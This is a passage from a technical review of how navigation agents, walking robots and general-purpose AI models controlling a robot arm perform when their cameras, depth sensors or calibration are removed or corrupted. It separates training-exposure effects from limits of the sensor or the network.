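This test has the same weakness as corrupting the camera of a finished agent. The agent had trained with its full memory, so the shortened memory was unfamiliar. The researchers also trained a separate agent for each memory length, and these agents did better than the original did when its memory was cut to the same length. Some of the apparent need for a long memory was therefore an exposure gap. But agents trained with 256 steps of memory, the most the researchers could manage, still did not match the unrestricted agent. Memory alone may not explain the remaining shortfall,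 because longer memories did not always improve performance in these runs, which the researchers attribute to a side effect of their training method.

### Transplanting a memory

In another experiment, a blind agent travelled to a goal, and a second blind agent then started from the same place with a copy of the first agent's final memory. The second agent had the same design and sensors, but had been trained separately to navigate with memories of this kind. Its SPL was 0.85, about the same as that of the best sighted agents, while the first agent's was 0.63.

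The contents of the trained memory explain about 0.13 of this 0.22 gain in SPL. In two control conditions, the second agent started with an empty memory or with one produced by an untrained network that the researchers had moved along the same route. In both, its SPL was 0.13 lower than with the trained memory. Part of the remaining gain arises because the comparison left out the 5% of routes on which the first agent had failed, which counted as zero in that agent's own average.

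The memory was as useful for the return journey as for the original one, which suggests that it holds more than a list of turns. In 216 attempts that the researchers labelled by hand, 62% of the first agent's paths included at least one loop, and the average loop took 101 steps. Using the memory, the second agent avoided many of these loops and sometimes crossed floor that the first had never touched. A separate network could reconstruct a rough floor plan from the memory. Its overlap with the true plan averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network.

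The same reconstruction from the memory of an agent with a depth camera produced a map that was better than an untrained network's by one measure and slightly worse by another. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that sighted agents have less need to build a map because they can solve the task in easier ways. If they are right, a test that covers the camera of a trained sighted agent will underestimate what is possible without a camera, because the agent's training never required the memory that blind agents depend on.

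These results may not apply to real robots, mainly because the agents had a perfect position sensor. Many robots estimate their movement from camera images, as Zhao and colleagues' agents did in the Habitat Challenge, so losing the camera would also make their position uncertain.

### Why finding an object is different

A blind agent looking for a chair has no coordinates to guide it. It may pass through the right room without detecting the chair, and it can't tell objects apart by bumping into them. More memory wouldn't help, because the agent never receives the information it needs to identify the chair.

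In *Solving Vision Tasks with Simple Photoreceptors Instead of Cameras*, Atanov, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained agents with and without cameras on two tasks in scans of real homes. In one task, the agent had to reach a given coordinate. In the other, it had to find a green sphere placed at a random spot 1.5 metres above the floor, without being given the sphere's location. All the agents received their own position and heading.

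| Agent | Reaching a coordinate (SPL) | Finding the sphere (success) |
|---|---|---|
| No camera | 0.445 | 11.9% |
| Camera in the usual position | 0.447 | 36.3% |
| Camera in an optimised position | 0.518 | 40.5% |

Removing the ordinary camera made no real difference to the first task, but it reduced the agent's successes in the second by two-thirds. Even so, a sphere of a known colour is an easy target, and telling a mug from a bowl would require more from the camera.

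The scores in the table are below what the sensors allow. Wijmans and colleagues' blind agents had similar information and reached an SPL of 0.63, well above the table's 0.445, although the test routes may not have been equally hard. Optimising the camera's position also improved both scores without adding pixels.

Atanov and colleagues mainly studied how little vision an agent needs. Their simplest sensor, a photoreceptor, measures only the average colour of the light from one direction. Agents with 32 photoreceptors clearly outperformed blind ones on both tasks and matched an agent with a 128-by-128-pixel camera and the same small network. A camera agent with a larger, more standard vision network did better. The photoreceptors had to be well placed, and agents with some random arrangements did no better than blind ones. In a real-world demonstration, a robot with 64 photoreceptors and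 no position sensor found a ball in an unfamiliar room, although it was trained only in simulation.

A short training run can easily be mistaken for a poor sensor. In one control task, an agent with four photoreceptors earned a reward of 605 out of a possible 1,000, but it earned 930 after longer training with the same photoreceptors.

### Pixels and usable sight

An agent can have enough pixels for a task and still fail to use the detail in them. In *Psychlab*, Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018) used eye-clinic methods to test an agent called UNREAL in a simulated world. They trained it to look at a ring with a gap in it, like the letter C, and report which way the gap faced. The ring got smaller as the agent improved. Acuity is the smallest ring size at which the viewer still answers reliably.

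UNREAL received images of 84 by 84 pixels. A person who viewed the test at 640 by 640 had much better acuity than UNREAL, and still had better acuity at 84 by 84. The smaller image must therefore have contained the necessary detail, but UNREAL was unable to use it. Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation because the agent had trained on this test, so the shortfall is better described as one of model ability. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the network lost fine detail when it reduced the image between its layers.

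The comparison involved only one person, who was one of the paper's authors, and UNREAL is a small network by today's standards. The agent did outperform that person when the ring was very faint, and it was about as good at seeing a circular pattern among scattered dots. The experiment shows that resolution alone does not determine acuity, but the size of the difference is not evidence about current models.

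Leibo and colleagues then changed how UNREAL's pixels were distributed. They rendered the scene at 168 by 168 pixels and kept more rows and columns near the centre than at the edges, roughly as the human eye does. The agent still received 84 by 84 pixels and used the same network, but it did better in all eight laser-tag games they tried. They had noticed that UNREAL learned faster about large objects, and the new sampling enlarged whatever the agent was looking at.

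### Varying the eye and the network together

If a network can fail to use detail that its camera captures, a larger network might make better use of a poor camera. In *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024) kept the camera the same and varied the network that processed its images. Their agent moved through a field, where it had to eat nourishing objects and avoid poisonous ones to stay alive. In the easiest version, the objects were red and blue apples. In the hardest, each was a small photograph from one of ten categories, such as cats or trucks.

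Small networks were enough for the apples, and seemed to work slightly better for agents without memory. With the photographs, agents without memory rarely survived for more than a few hundred frames, however large their vision network was, while an agent that did nothing survived for 200 frames. Agents with memory lived much longer, and a larger vision network helped them. Training for five times as long added about 20% to their lifespan. Since every agent saw the same 160-by-120 image, much of the failure on photographs came from the network and its training.

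In *What if eye...?*, Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025) varied both the eye and the network. They measured the eye's acuity by how many pairs of light and dark stripes it could resolve per degree of its view. The agents performed three tasks: getting through a maze, choosing a target from similar-looking spheres (detection), and doing the same when the spheres moved (tracking).

Larger networks improved performance on all three tasks, but only if acuity increased too. With a coarse eye, performance levelled off as the network grew. A sharper eye also brought little benefit when the network was too small to use it. Detection needed much higher acuity than the maze. In tracking, giving the agent more past frames partly made up for a smaller network.

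The levelling-off resembles Majumdar and colleagues' theoretical ceilings, but it is weaker evidence because it comes only from the agents that Tiwary and colleagues trained. According to the study's January 2025 preprint, each agent in the evolution experiments trained for at most 1 million steps, compared with 2 billion for the blind navigators. The fitted curves also changed between versions. Detection performance, for example, grew with network size to the power 0.85 in the preprint and 0.74 in the published article. The general pattern is plausible, but the exact numbers are unreliable.

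In another part of the study, a search procedure evolved the agents' eyes over many generations, training each new agent from scratch and keeping the designs that performed best. Agents in the maze ended up with seven small eyes spread around the body, each with four light receptors. Agents that had to pick out a target developed two forward-facing eyes with 225 receptors each. Both groups had started with one eye and one receptor, so the difference came from the task.

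Without a lens, the detection agents evolved smaller and smaller pupils, which reduced blur but let in less light and so increased noise. Their performance then stopped improving. When the researchers allowed lenses to evolve as well, the pupils widened again and the agents found the target reliably. Every agent had trained with its own eyes, so this improvement came from the change in optics.

### Poor sight and planning

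The effect of a poor sensor can also depend on the agent's other abilities. In *The Introspective Agent* (Pratt, Weihs and Farhadi, 2022), a simulated predator chased prey around three obstacles. It could see perfectly up to a certain distance and not at all beyond it. The researchers also varied how far ahead the predator planned by changing how much weight its training gave to later rewards. At the highest setting, a reward 50 steps away kept about 60% of its value, while at the middle setting it kept less than 3%.

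The table gives the number of prey caught in 10,000 steps at average speed. Each predator had the same range of sight in training and in the test.

| Range of sight | Little planning | Medium planning | Most planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 42 | 38 | 40 |
| Medium | 50 | 60 | 74 |
| Long | 66 | 118 | 132 |

Better planning doubled the catch when agents had long sight but made no difference when they had short sight. The residual gap therefore depends on the planner as well as the sensor. Going from long to short sight cut the weakest planner's catch from 66 to 42, or by 36%, and the best planner's from 132 to 40, or by 70%. An experiment that used only weak planners would have greatly underestimated the value of long sight.

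Pratt and colleagues also trained predators with long sight and tested them with short sight. Planning did help these predators. Predators that had only ever had short sight apparently did not learn to plan in a useful way.

### Blur that does lasting damage

Poor input early in training can also lower a network's performance after the input improves. The evidence comes from networks that classify images and videos, not from agents that act. Achille, Rovere and Soatto reported in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019) that blurring an image classifier's training images only at the start of training could permanently lower its accuracy. The term "critical period" comes from biology, where a weak eye left uncorrected in early childhood can have poor vision for life.

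Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, tested what happens when only one of a network's two inputs is poor. They cut small photographs in half and sent the left and right halves through separate pathways, which joined later in the network. They blurred the right half for a number of passes through the training data, then removed the blur and trained for another 180 passes.

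To see which half the network was using, they measured how much each unit near the output varied when one half of the image changed and the other stayed the same. If V_L is the variation due to the left half and V_R the variation due to the right, the balance is

(V_L − V_R) / (V_L + V_R)

A value of 1 means the unit responds only to the left half, −1 only to the right, and 0 to both equally. After normal training, most units were near zero. After a long enough period of early blur, they responded almost entirely to the left half, although the right had been sharp for 180 passes. Accuracy also fell further the longer the blur had lasted, but it changed less than the units did because the left half alone was often enough to identify the object.

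A simple case helps explain why one input can affect learning from another. In a linear network with a single layer, and with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the weight *w* that connects an input to an output changes in proportion to

C − w

where C is the correlation between that input and the correct output. No other input appears in the expression, so disabling one has no effect on the rest. With a second layer, the inputs share the same intermediate units, and disabling one can delay learning from another. A linear network eventually recovers from this. The nonlinear networks that Kleinman and colleagues tested did not, and the damage was greater in deeper ones.

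A similar effect occurred in a network that identified human actions from two frames of a video. For a limited period, the network trained on pairs of frames from unrelated videos, so it could learn nothing from the movement between them. When this happened early in training, final accuracy fell by up to 20%. The damage largely disappeared if the network first learned to fill in hidden parts of the frames, a task in which each frame provides clues about the other.

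These results make it harder to separate training exposure from model ability. Two networks can have the same architecture, the same 180 passes of training on sharp images and the same sharp test images, yet one can perform worse because of its earlier training. That early exposure has reduced what the network can extract from a good image, and more exposure of the usual kind does not repair this. R(c,c) doesn't capture the effect because it specifies the kind of input an agent trained on but not the order.

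If embodied agents behave in the same way, a robot that learned with a faulty camera might still make little use of it after a repair. An agent trained from the start with a blurred camera might also use blurred images less well than one that learned with sharp images first and practised with blur later, so R(d,d) could depend on when the blur began. OpenVLA may have recovered so well when Xie and colleagues returned it to clean data partly because it was already trained when the corruption started.

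## Walking robots with failing depth cameras

Legged robots can still use proprioception when mud or darkness disables their cameras. Proprioception is a more realistic substitute for sight than the perfect position sensor used by Wijmans and colleagues' blind navigators. Experiments with walking robots show when a second sense can replace a failing one, and how easily a gap in training can be mistaken for a limit of the sensor.

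### Walking without sight

A blind policy for a walking robot receives only proprioception. *SleepWalking* (2026) explains that such a policy can't observe the terrain directly and must infer the shape of the ground from recent body readings and contacts. If a foot stops sooner than expected, for example, it has probably hit a step, and the policy can lift the foot higher.

This works only if the contact comes early enough. On solid stairs, the foot hits the vertical face of the step before the robot has to climb it. At a gap, the robot may get no sign until its foot meets no ground, and by then it is already falling. *StairMaster* (2026) reports that blind policies can climb solid stairs but become unreliable on open ones, where a leg can slip through. An exception is *CTBC* (2025), in which a blind two-legged robot with wheels climbed open stairs with 20-centimetre steps by lifting a leg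 whenever its wheel struck the edge of a tread.

The best way to measure what a depth camera adds is to train a blind policy on the same terrain as the sighted one. *No More Blind Spots* (2025) did this in simulation with a two-legged robot. The sighted policy did better than the blind one, especially on the hardest stairs and blocks. The blind robot's feet often hit obstacles.

### A robot that learned when to ignore its map

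Developers usually want a robot to use its camera when it works and walk blind when it doesn't. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, trained one network to do both. Their four-legged robot, ANYmal, used lidar or depth cameras to build a map of the ground heights around it. The network combined this map with the body readings as follows:

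b = g(b′) + α × l

Here b′ is a running summary of both senses, *l* is the network's description of the terrain map, and *g* is a small learned network. The values of α, between 0 and 1, determine how much of *l* enters the final estimate *b*. The network computes α from b′, so it can learn to reduce the map's influence when the map conflicts with the leg sensors' readings.

During training, 60% of episodes had ordinary map errors, 30% had large offsets, and 10% had so much noise that the map was useless. With its sensors covered, the real robot hit the first of two stairs, revised its estimate of the ground and climbed both. It also corrected its estimate after stepping on soft foam that looked solid and after hitting a transparent block that its sensors had missed.

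Sight still helped with higher steps. An earlier blind controller began to fail at 20 centimetres, while the new one reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres. But the two controllers were also trained differently, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from sight.

### Switching between two controllers

Another approach is to train separate policies for walking with and without sight, and switch between them. In *VB-Com*, Ren, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a vision policy and a blind policy for humanoid robots on gaps, hurdles and tall obstacles. For each policy, another network estimates the total reward the robot would earn by using that policy for a short period. The robot normally uses the vision policy, and switches to the blind policy when the blind policy's estimate is higher or when the estimates fall suddenly. The estimating networks receive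 only body readings, so a bad map can't affect their estimates, but the robot usually has to stumble before it switches.

The simulation tests used the hardest terrain. In the noisiest condition, random values replaced the whole terrain map.

| Policy | Terrain map | Goals completed | Attempts ending in failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Clean | 73.6% | 42% |
| Vision | Random | 48.7% | 69% |
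| Vision, trained with the noise | Random | 80.5% | 32% |
| Blind | None | 83.8% | 33% |
| VB-Com | Random | 84.8% | 29% |

The exposure gap is 31.8 points, but the random map contained no terrain information for the noise-trained policy to recover. The policy had learned to ignore the map, and Ren and colleagues found that it behaved much like the blind policy, reacting after it touched an obstacle.

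The residual gap is about −7 points because the vision policy did worse with a clean map than the noise-trained policy did with a random map. It also did worse than the blind policy. Ren and colleagues suggest that the map was too short, since it extended only 5 centimetres further than the widest gaps. A short map could limit how much sight helps, but the policy could have ignored the map, so training had not found the best use of the sensors. Sight did reduce contact with obstacles, from 2.6% of steps for the blind policy to 1.4% for the vision policy.

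In *RENet*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) used the depth images themselves to decide when the robot should rely on them. Their four-legged robot has one policy and two estimators that supply the policy with information about the robot's movement and surroundings. One estimator uses depth and body readings, and the other uses body readings alone. A separate network, trained on normal simulated images, compresses and reconstructs each pair of depth images. A large reconstruction error suggests that the current images are unusual, so the robot switches to the body-only estimator, with a filter to prevent rapid switching back and forth.

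On flat ground in simulation, robots using only the depth-based estimator wobbled under mild noise and fell under the strongest noise. With switching, they kept walking. On a real robot, the system also switched whenever the camera came very close to a high stair. The images were unusual because the real camera can't measure distances below about 10 centimetres and the simulated one could, but they weren't necessarily useless. The switch was harmless because the robot could climb stairs without depth images.

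Robots also have to be trained to fall back on walking blind. *PROOF* uses a teacher with an accurate terrain map to train a student with a depth camera. During some of the teacher's practice on ordinary ground, the training procedure hides the map, so the teacher learns to walk blind. The student copies this behaviour when its images are corrupted. Under strong corruption in simulation, students whose teacher had never practised blind failed in every attempt, even on rough flat ground. When the teacher had practised blind, the students' success rates on five kinds of ordinary terrain ranged from 73% to 96%. Adding a gate that blocks corrupted visual features raised the range to between 95% and 100%.

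The gate may explain why PROOF's real robot climbed stairs more reliably with blank depth images than with motion blur. In simulation, the gate closed on 97% of corrupted steps when training had included that kind of corruption, but on only 76% when it had not. Training included blank images but not motion blur, so the gate may have blocked the blank images and let misleading blurred ones through. If so, the blur failures would be due to a gap in training.

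### How CAP rebuilds the depth image

A switch discards the whole image even when only part of it is damaged. *CAP* (2026) describes a system for the Unitree G1 humanoid that tries to recover the useful part and always keeps a second pathway for body readings active.

The visual pathway is a recurrent network based on DreamerV3, one of the algorithms in Wisniewski and colleagues' maze experiments. Ten times a second, it receives a depth image of 64 by 48 pixels, the robot's body readings and its recent actions, and it updates a running summary *h*. During training, the simulator corrupts the image that the network receives. It also renders a clean image from the same position, with the camera held level, and the network has to reproduce this clean image. Training minimises

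L = −log p(d* | h, z) − log p(o | h, z) + β × KL

where d* is the clean image, *o* is the set of body readings, and *z* represents the current scene given the latest observations. The first two terms penalise poor reconstructions of the image and the body readings. The KL term, weighted by β, measures how far *z* differs from what the network would have predicted without those observations. Reducing it teaches the network to predict through short interruptions. A standard version of this network would learn to reproduce the image it received, including the noise.

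The body-sense pathway runs 50 times a second and never receives depth data. It compresses the last five body readings into 16 numbers and learns by predicting the next reading. The walking policy receives these numbers, 32 numbers derived from the visual summary, and the current body readings. It combines the outputs of four smaller networks, called experts, to choose the leg movements. Both pathways stay on, so the policy has to learn how much to rely on each.

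The depth images get gradually worse during training. Random errors, invalid pixels, rectangular patches, covered edges and blank frames increase with a severity level *n* from 0 to 10. A simulated robot's level rises by one if it succeeds often enough and falls by one if it fails too often.

Training also randomly disrupts the visual summary after the network has produced it, with probability

p = (n / 10) × p_max

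where p_max is the highest probability allowed. The training procedure replaces the summary with zeros, adds noise to it, or swaps it with the summary from another simulated robot. This matters because the visual network can keep predicting familiar terrain after the camera fails. In one test with a fully covered camera, a robot climbed four stairs onto flat ground and took one unnecessary high step before walking normally. A version trained without this disruption took two. In the ordinary noisy test, the disruption made little difference, with success at 97.9% with it and 97.5% without it.

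### The same noise training with different networks

CAP's developers compared it with two other policies that use depth. "Hiking" follows the design in *Hiking in the Wild* (Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which passes depth images directly to the walking policy without learning to reconstruct anything. The other follows *PIE* (2024), which also learns to estimate the robot's state and the shape of the surrounding ground. The developers trained both with the same rewards, terrain and rising noise levels as CAP.

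The tests used stairs, platforms, gaps and hurdles near the top of the difficulty range. In the noisy test, roughly half the pixels in a typical frame were invalid, in addition to the other corruptions. The averages below cover all four terrains.

| Policy | Trained with rising noise? | Clean depth, average | Noisy depth, average | Noisy depth, gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiking | Yes | 91.3% | 47.6% | 1.7% |
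| PIE | Yes | 97.9% | 88.4% | 96.7% |
| CAP | Yes | 99.6% | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| CAP without noise training | No | 99.6% | 89.2% | 89.8% |

Without noise training, CAP lost 10.4 points when the depth images became noisy. Training with noise recovered 8.7 of those points, which is the exposure gap, and left a residual gap of 1.7. The noise training did not lower performance on clean images.

Hiking and CAP differ by 50 points on noisy images, though both had the same noise training and faced the same pattern of corruption. The difference must come from how the systems process depth and how they learn to do so, not from exposure to noise or missing information.

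The difference was greatest on gaps. Hiking crossed only 1.7% of them even though it had trained on noisy images, while PIE and CAP crossed nearly all of them using the same kind of images. Hiking's R(d,d) was therefore far below what was possible with that sensor.

CAP without noise training did about as well as PIE with it, so a suitable design can provide as much robustness as exposure does in another system. But the CAP paper reports that Hiking and PIE both collapsed under corrupted depth without noise training. Exposure evidently took PIE from near-total failure to 88.4%, a much larger effect than the 8.7 points for CAP. The size of an exposure gap therefore depends on the network as well as the sensor.

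It's less clear which part of CAP's design made it robust. Removing the body-sense pathway lowered its score on noisy depth to 94.3%, and replacing the four experts with a single network lowered it to 91.2%. But the tests did not include an otherwise identical version that learned to reproduce the noisy image instead of the clean one. CAP's advantage over Hiking and PIE may partly come from its memory or from other features of its training, so the comparison doesn't prove that rebuilding clean depth was the cause.

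### Comparing CAP with a switching system

CAP's developers also built a switching system modelled on RENet. In their main comparison, the system's average success rate fell from 93.6% on clean depth to 20.1% on noisy depth. With noisy depth, it still succeeded in 80.6% of attempts on stairs, but failed every attempt on platforms, gaps and hurdles.

This comparison put the switching system at a disadvantage. It had trained only with mild sensor noise, while CAP had trained with severe noise. Its threshold for switching came from clean images, so heavy noise made it walk blind, and its blind mode had never trained on platforms, gaps or hurdles. The zeros therefore don't show that the noisy images were useless or that switching can't work.

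The appendix to *CAP* reports a fairer test, in which another switching system had the same main networks, equal training capacity and the same noise training as CAP. The developers chose that system's threshold using both clean and noisy images. The averages below include a fifth terrain, a mixed one, except under full cover, which was tested only on stairs.

| Depth images | Matched switching system | CAP |
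|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.0% | 99.4% |
| Low corruption | 91.9% | 98.7% |
| High corruption | 86.3% | 97.6% |
| Fully covered, stairs only | 85.0% | 93.8% |

Training and the choice of threshold had evidently caused most of the original system's failure. CAP still led by 11.3 points under high corruption, but this is not quite a comparison between combining the senses and switching between them. The matched system's best threshold was so high that it used its blind mode less than 1% of the time, so in practice it was a depth-based policy.

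The same applies to the test with a covered camera. The developers chose the threshold without including that condition, and the system kept using its visual pathway even when the images were useless. A lower threshold might have helped on stairs with the camera covered, but it would have done worse under partial corruption. The fairer test supports the idea that partly damaged depth data is worth using, because the robot performed best with a threshold that kept it relying on that data.

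### Covering the camera on a real robot

CAP's developers then tested their trained policy on a real G1, without further training. It made five attempts on each terrain in each condition.

| Camera | Stairs | Platform | Gap | Mixed terrain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 20/20 |
| Partly covered | 5/5 | 4/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 19/20 |
| Fully covered | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/20 |

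Five attempts are too few to estimate success rates precisely, but the difference between stairs and the other terrains with the camera fully covered is too large to be luck. The partly covered camera clearly still provided enough information for these obstacles. In another demonstration, the robot climbed stairs with its camera covered, then crossed a gap after the experimenters uncovered the camera.

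One explanation is that a robot can feel its way up stairs but has to see a gap or platform in advance. Another is that CAP's training differed between these terrains. On stairs, it included long periods with no usable depth. On platforms, gaps and hurdles, the developers left out the most severe noise profile and limited blank frames to 5% of the time, or one second of a 20-second episode. Randomly disrupting visual features may have given the robot some practice without sight on those obstacles, but it never trained on them with a camera that stayed covered.

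The robot had practised losing its camera this way on stairs, but not on the other terrains. On those terrains, the full-cover trials therefore removed information that might be essential and also put the robot in an unfamiliar situation, so the failures alone don't prove a sensor limit.

Other systems have the same confound. Zhang and colleagues always trained RENet with vision on gaps and platforms, and PROOF never hides the terrain map on its parkour obstacles. This is sensible if blind practice on those obstacles would mostly produce falls. But a robot trained this way has never practiced them blind, so its failures there without vision can't test the assumption that the obstacles require sight.

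### Whether platforms and gaps require sight

The necessary control is a policy trained without vision on the difficult terrain, because a covered camera would not be unfamiliar to it. CAP's simulations included a blind policy with the same rewards and terrains as the other baselines. Its average success on platforms, gaps and hurdles stayed near the bottom of the scale, but it did well enough on stairs to be the benchmark for CAP with a failed camera. The low success on platforms, gaps and hurdles suggests that CAP's failures in hardware tests were at least partly due to missing information. However, the average combines the three obstacles, and a better blind policy might have succeeded more often.

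Platforms may not require sight as strictly as CAP's results suggest. *STEP* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested another humanoid controller in simulation with its depth image frozen throughout. It climbed stairs in 100% of attempts, descended them in 84.5%, and succeeded on 89.1% of high platforms, but failed every attempt on gaps and stepping stones. This difference is plausible because a robot can touch a platform's vertical face before climbing, much as it can with a tall stair.

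The comparison with CAP is imperfect because a frozen image might still contain useful information, and the robots and platform heights differed. STEP's controller also moves the whole body, while CAP's moves only the legs. Even so, the platform failures in CAP's trials now seem more likely to come from that robot's training or body than from a general limit of walking without a working camera.

Lyu and colleagues trained STEP to predict visual features from body readings, body features from depth, and its own next internal state. When they removed these prediction tasks from training, success on high platforms with the frozen image fell from 89.1% to 71.2%. On stepping stones, where the robot needed fresh images, a delay of only 20 milliseconds cut success to zero for the version trained without the tasks. The full version still succeeded in 88.6% of attempts, so the delayed images contained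 enough information to cross the stones.

Memory can also help when sight fails just before an obstacle. *REAL* (2026) tested this by blocking a four-legged robot's view one metre before obstacles. A controller that remembered the terrain got further than the comparison controllers, although its movements were still unstable. If the camera is covered from the start, the robot has seen no terrain to remember, so the test doesn't show what a robot can do after a sudden failure.

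Gaps are the terrain that most strongly suggests a sensor limit, but Ren and colleagues' blind policy is evidence that the limit isn't absolute. The policy trained on gaps, hurdles and tall obstacles, and completed 83.8% of goals across them. If the three terrains counted equally, it completed at least 51% of the goals on gaps, even if it never failed on the other two. On a real robot, VB-Com used its blind policy to recover from a missed step into a gap by taking a longer step forward. Ren and colleagues note that this fails if the foot has nowhere suitable to land.

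Several differences could explain why this blind policy did so much better than CAP's. It controlled the arms as well as the legs, and it received the directions of the next two goals. Its score also counted each goal separately, so a robot that fell late in the course still earned most of the credit, whereas CAP's robots had to reach the end of the terrain.

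## General-purpose AI models controlling robots with fewer sensors

Developers trained the walking robots' networks specifically for walking and chose how much sensor failure to include in the training. General-purpose AI models such as Claude and Gemini can also control robots, but the people who test them this way usually don't know what the models were trained on. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) at Apple gave such models control of a robot arm and then removed some of the sensory input.

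### Controlling an arm by writing code

The model controls the arm by writing short Python programs. A program can read the cameras and the arm's own position, and can command a movement as a list of waypoints, each with a gripper position, an orientation and an arrival time. The surrounding software, called AMP1, rejects movements that are too fast or out of reach. In its basic form, AMP1 has no ready-made routines for grasping or placing, so the model has to work these out. After each program runs, the model receives the printed results and any requested images, and writes the next program. Each request to the model counts as one model call.

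With full input, the model gets colour images and depth readings from two fixed cameras and one on the robot's wrist. It also gets calibration data describing each camera's position, direction and optics, which a program needs to convert a pixel into a place on the table. Perception tools combine the depth readings and give the model a list of objects with their sizes and positions.

Bagherieh and colleagues tested the system mainly on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tabletop tasks such as packing canned food into a bin, with ten attempts at each. Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 85.6% of attempts and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 82.8%, compared with 28.0% for the VLA π0.5. On real robot arms, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of 108 trials and π0.5 in 30.

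### Taking the input away in steps

The sensor experiment tested each of four Claude models at five levels of input. The table shows the results for Opus 5.5 at the four levels that include images.

| Input | Success | Model calls per attempt | How the model locates an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, depth, calibration and perception tools | 82.8% | 34.8 | Reads its position from the list of objects |
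| Colour, depth and calibration | 81.9% | 38.7 | Finds it in an image and looks up the depth |
| Colour and calibration | 81.1% | 46.3 | Compares views from different places |
| Colour only | 75.8% | 53.5 | Calibrates a camera first, then compares views |

Removing the tools and the depth readings hardly affected success. The 95% confidence interval for the score with full input runs from 80.6% to 84.9%, which includes the next two scores. However, the model needed 54% more calls with colour images alone than with full input.

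With colour images alone, Opus 5.5's success rate fell by 7 points, but the rate of failures caused by its own errors may have more than doubled. With full input, the model's own errors caused about 6% of attempts to fail. Faults in the benchmark, such as objects too wide for the gripper or automatic checks that rejected correct results, spoiled about 11% of attempts and accounted for about two-thirds of failures. If these faults spoiled as many attempts with colour images alone, failures from the model's own errors rose to about 13% of attempts.

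### How the model recovered depth

A single pixel gives the direction of an object but not its distance. A second view from another place gives a second direction, and the object lies where the two lines meet. This is triangulation. In the simplest case, the two views face the same way from points a distance *b* apart. If a point on the object shifts by *d* pixels between the images, and *f* is the camera's focal length measured in pixels, the distance to the object is

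Z = f × b / d

The wrist camera has a focal length of about 660 pixels, calculated from its field of view and image size. If it photographs an object half a metre away from two positions 10 centimetres apart, the object shifts by about 130 pixels between the images. An error of one pixel in that shift changes the estimated distance by only 4 millimetres. Sharp colour images therefore contain enough depth information for many grasps, provided the model matches the right points.

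Triangulation requires calibration, so when Bagherieh and colleagues withheld that too, the model had to work it out. It did this most reliably with the wrist camera, because it always knew where the gripper was. It took pictures from several known gripper positions, used a standard method to find the same small features in different pictures, and then chose the values that minimised

Σ (observed position − predicted position)²

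The sum includes every matched feature in every picture. A feature's predicted position in a picture depends on the camera's optics, how the camera is mounted on the gripper, and where the feature is in the room. The calculation solves for all three.

In one attempt at packing two cans, the model first took five pictures while shifting, lowering and turning the gripper. From these it calculated that the camera was 2.8 metres up the gripper's axis, which was plainly wrong. Because the gripper had not been tilted, moving the camera and the whole scene by the same amount along that axis would have produced identical pictures. The model recognised this, took two more pictures with the gripper tilted, and repeated the calculation with all seven. Calibrating the camera and locating the objects took 16 of the attempt's 44 model calls, all before the first grasp.

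In LaValle's terms, the first five pictures left many possible camera positions in the same group, and tilting the gripper separated them. Without the depth sensor and the calibration, the robot lost a convenient source of information but could still obtain that information by moving and calculating. Its perceptual capacity with colour images alone is at least 75.8% on these tasks.

RoboLab's time limit largely excludes the extra time, because the simulation pauses while the model reasons and only the arm's movements count. On the real arms, successful attempts took an average of 280 seconds, including 211 seconds of reasoning and other computation. If that part grew by 54%, in line with the number of model calls, an attempt would take about six and a half minutes. Triangulating with one moving camera also requires the scene to stay still between pictures, as it did in most of these tasks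 but would not with a ball rolling across the table.

### Working with one camera

Opus 5.5 also performed almost as well with fewer cameras. With depth, calibration and perception tools available, it succeeded in 82.8% of attempts with all the cameras, 80.8% with only the fixed ones and 80.0% with only the wrist camera. At each level of input that included images, success rates differed by no more than three percentage points between camera arrangements.

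The wrist camera usually shows only part of the table, so the model moved it to see more, a strategy known as active perception. In one attempt, the model had to put seven cubes and blocks in a bin. It raised the gripper to 62 centimetres above the table for an overview, then moved it 20 centimetres towards the robot, which brought a missing block into view. From that height, two of the cubes appeared about 2 centimetres tall instead of 5. The model therefore lowered the camera over each object before picking it up, and used the closer view to choose an angle at which the gripper would not hit a neighbouring block.

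Touch also provided information. When something outside the cameras' view blocked the arm, the model inferred that an upper shelf was there and changed its approach. Wijmans and colleagues' blind navigators similarly inferred walls from steps that fell short.

All these simulations removed sensors but kept the remaining images sharp, the depth readings free of noise and the calibration data exact, so the results don't show how the model would handle a dirty lens or a faulty depth camera. The real arms provide some evidence about incorrect data, because their calibration was imperfect. When the gripper missed its target, the model compared the gripper's position in the image with the commanded position and corrected for the difference, which was about 3 centimetres in one case. Calibration errors still contributed to collisions. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 94 of 108 trials when a collision that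 stopped the arm ended the trial, and in 104 when the model could restart the arm and continue.

### The same images with different models

Weaker models' success rates fell much more when the sensory input was reduced. Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, succeeded in 51.6% of attempts with full input and 10.7% with colour images alone. It kept 21% of its original success rate, while Opus 5.5 kept 92%. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 75.8% of attempts with colour images alone, using the same cameras and controls, so missing information cannot explain most of Haiku 5.5's failures.

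The models also began to fail at different points. Opus 4.5, an older model that scored 35.2% with full input, got much worse as soon as it lost the perception tools. Haiku 5.5 did worse when it lost both the tools and the depth readings, and Sonnet 5.5 when it lost calibration as well. None of these three made many more model calls as the input got poorer, whereas Opus 5.5 did much more work to make up for the missing data.

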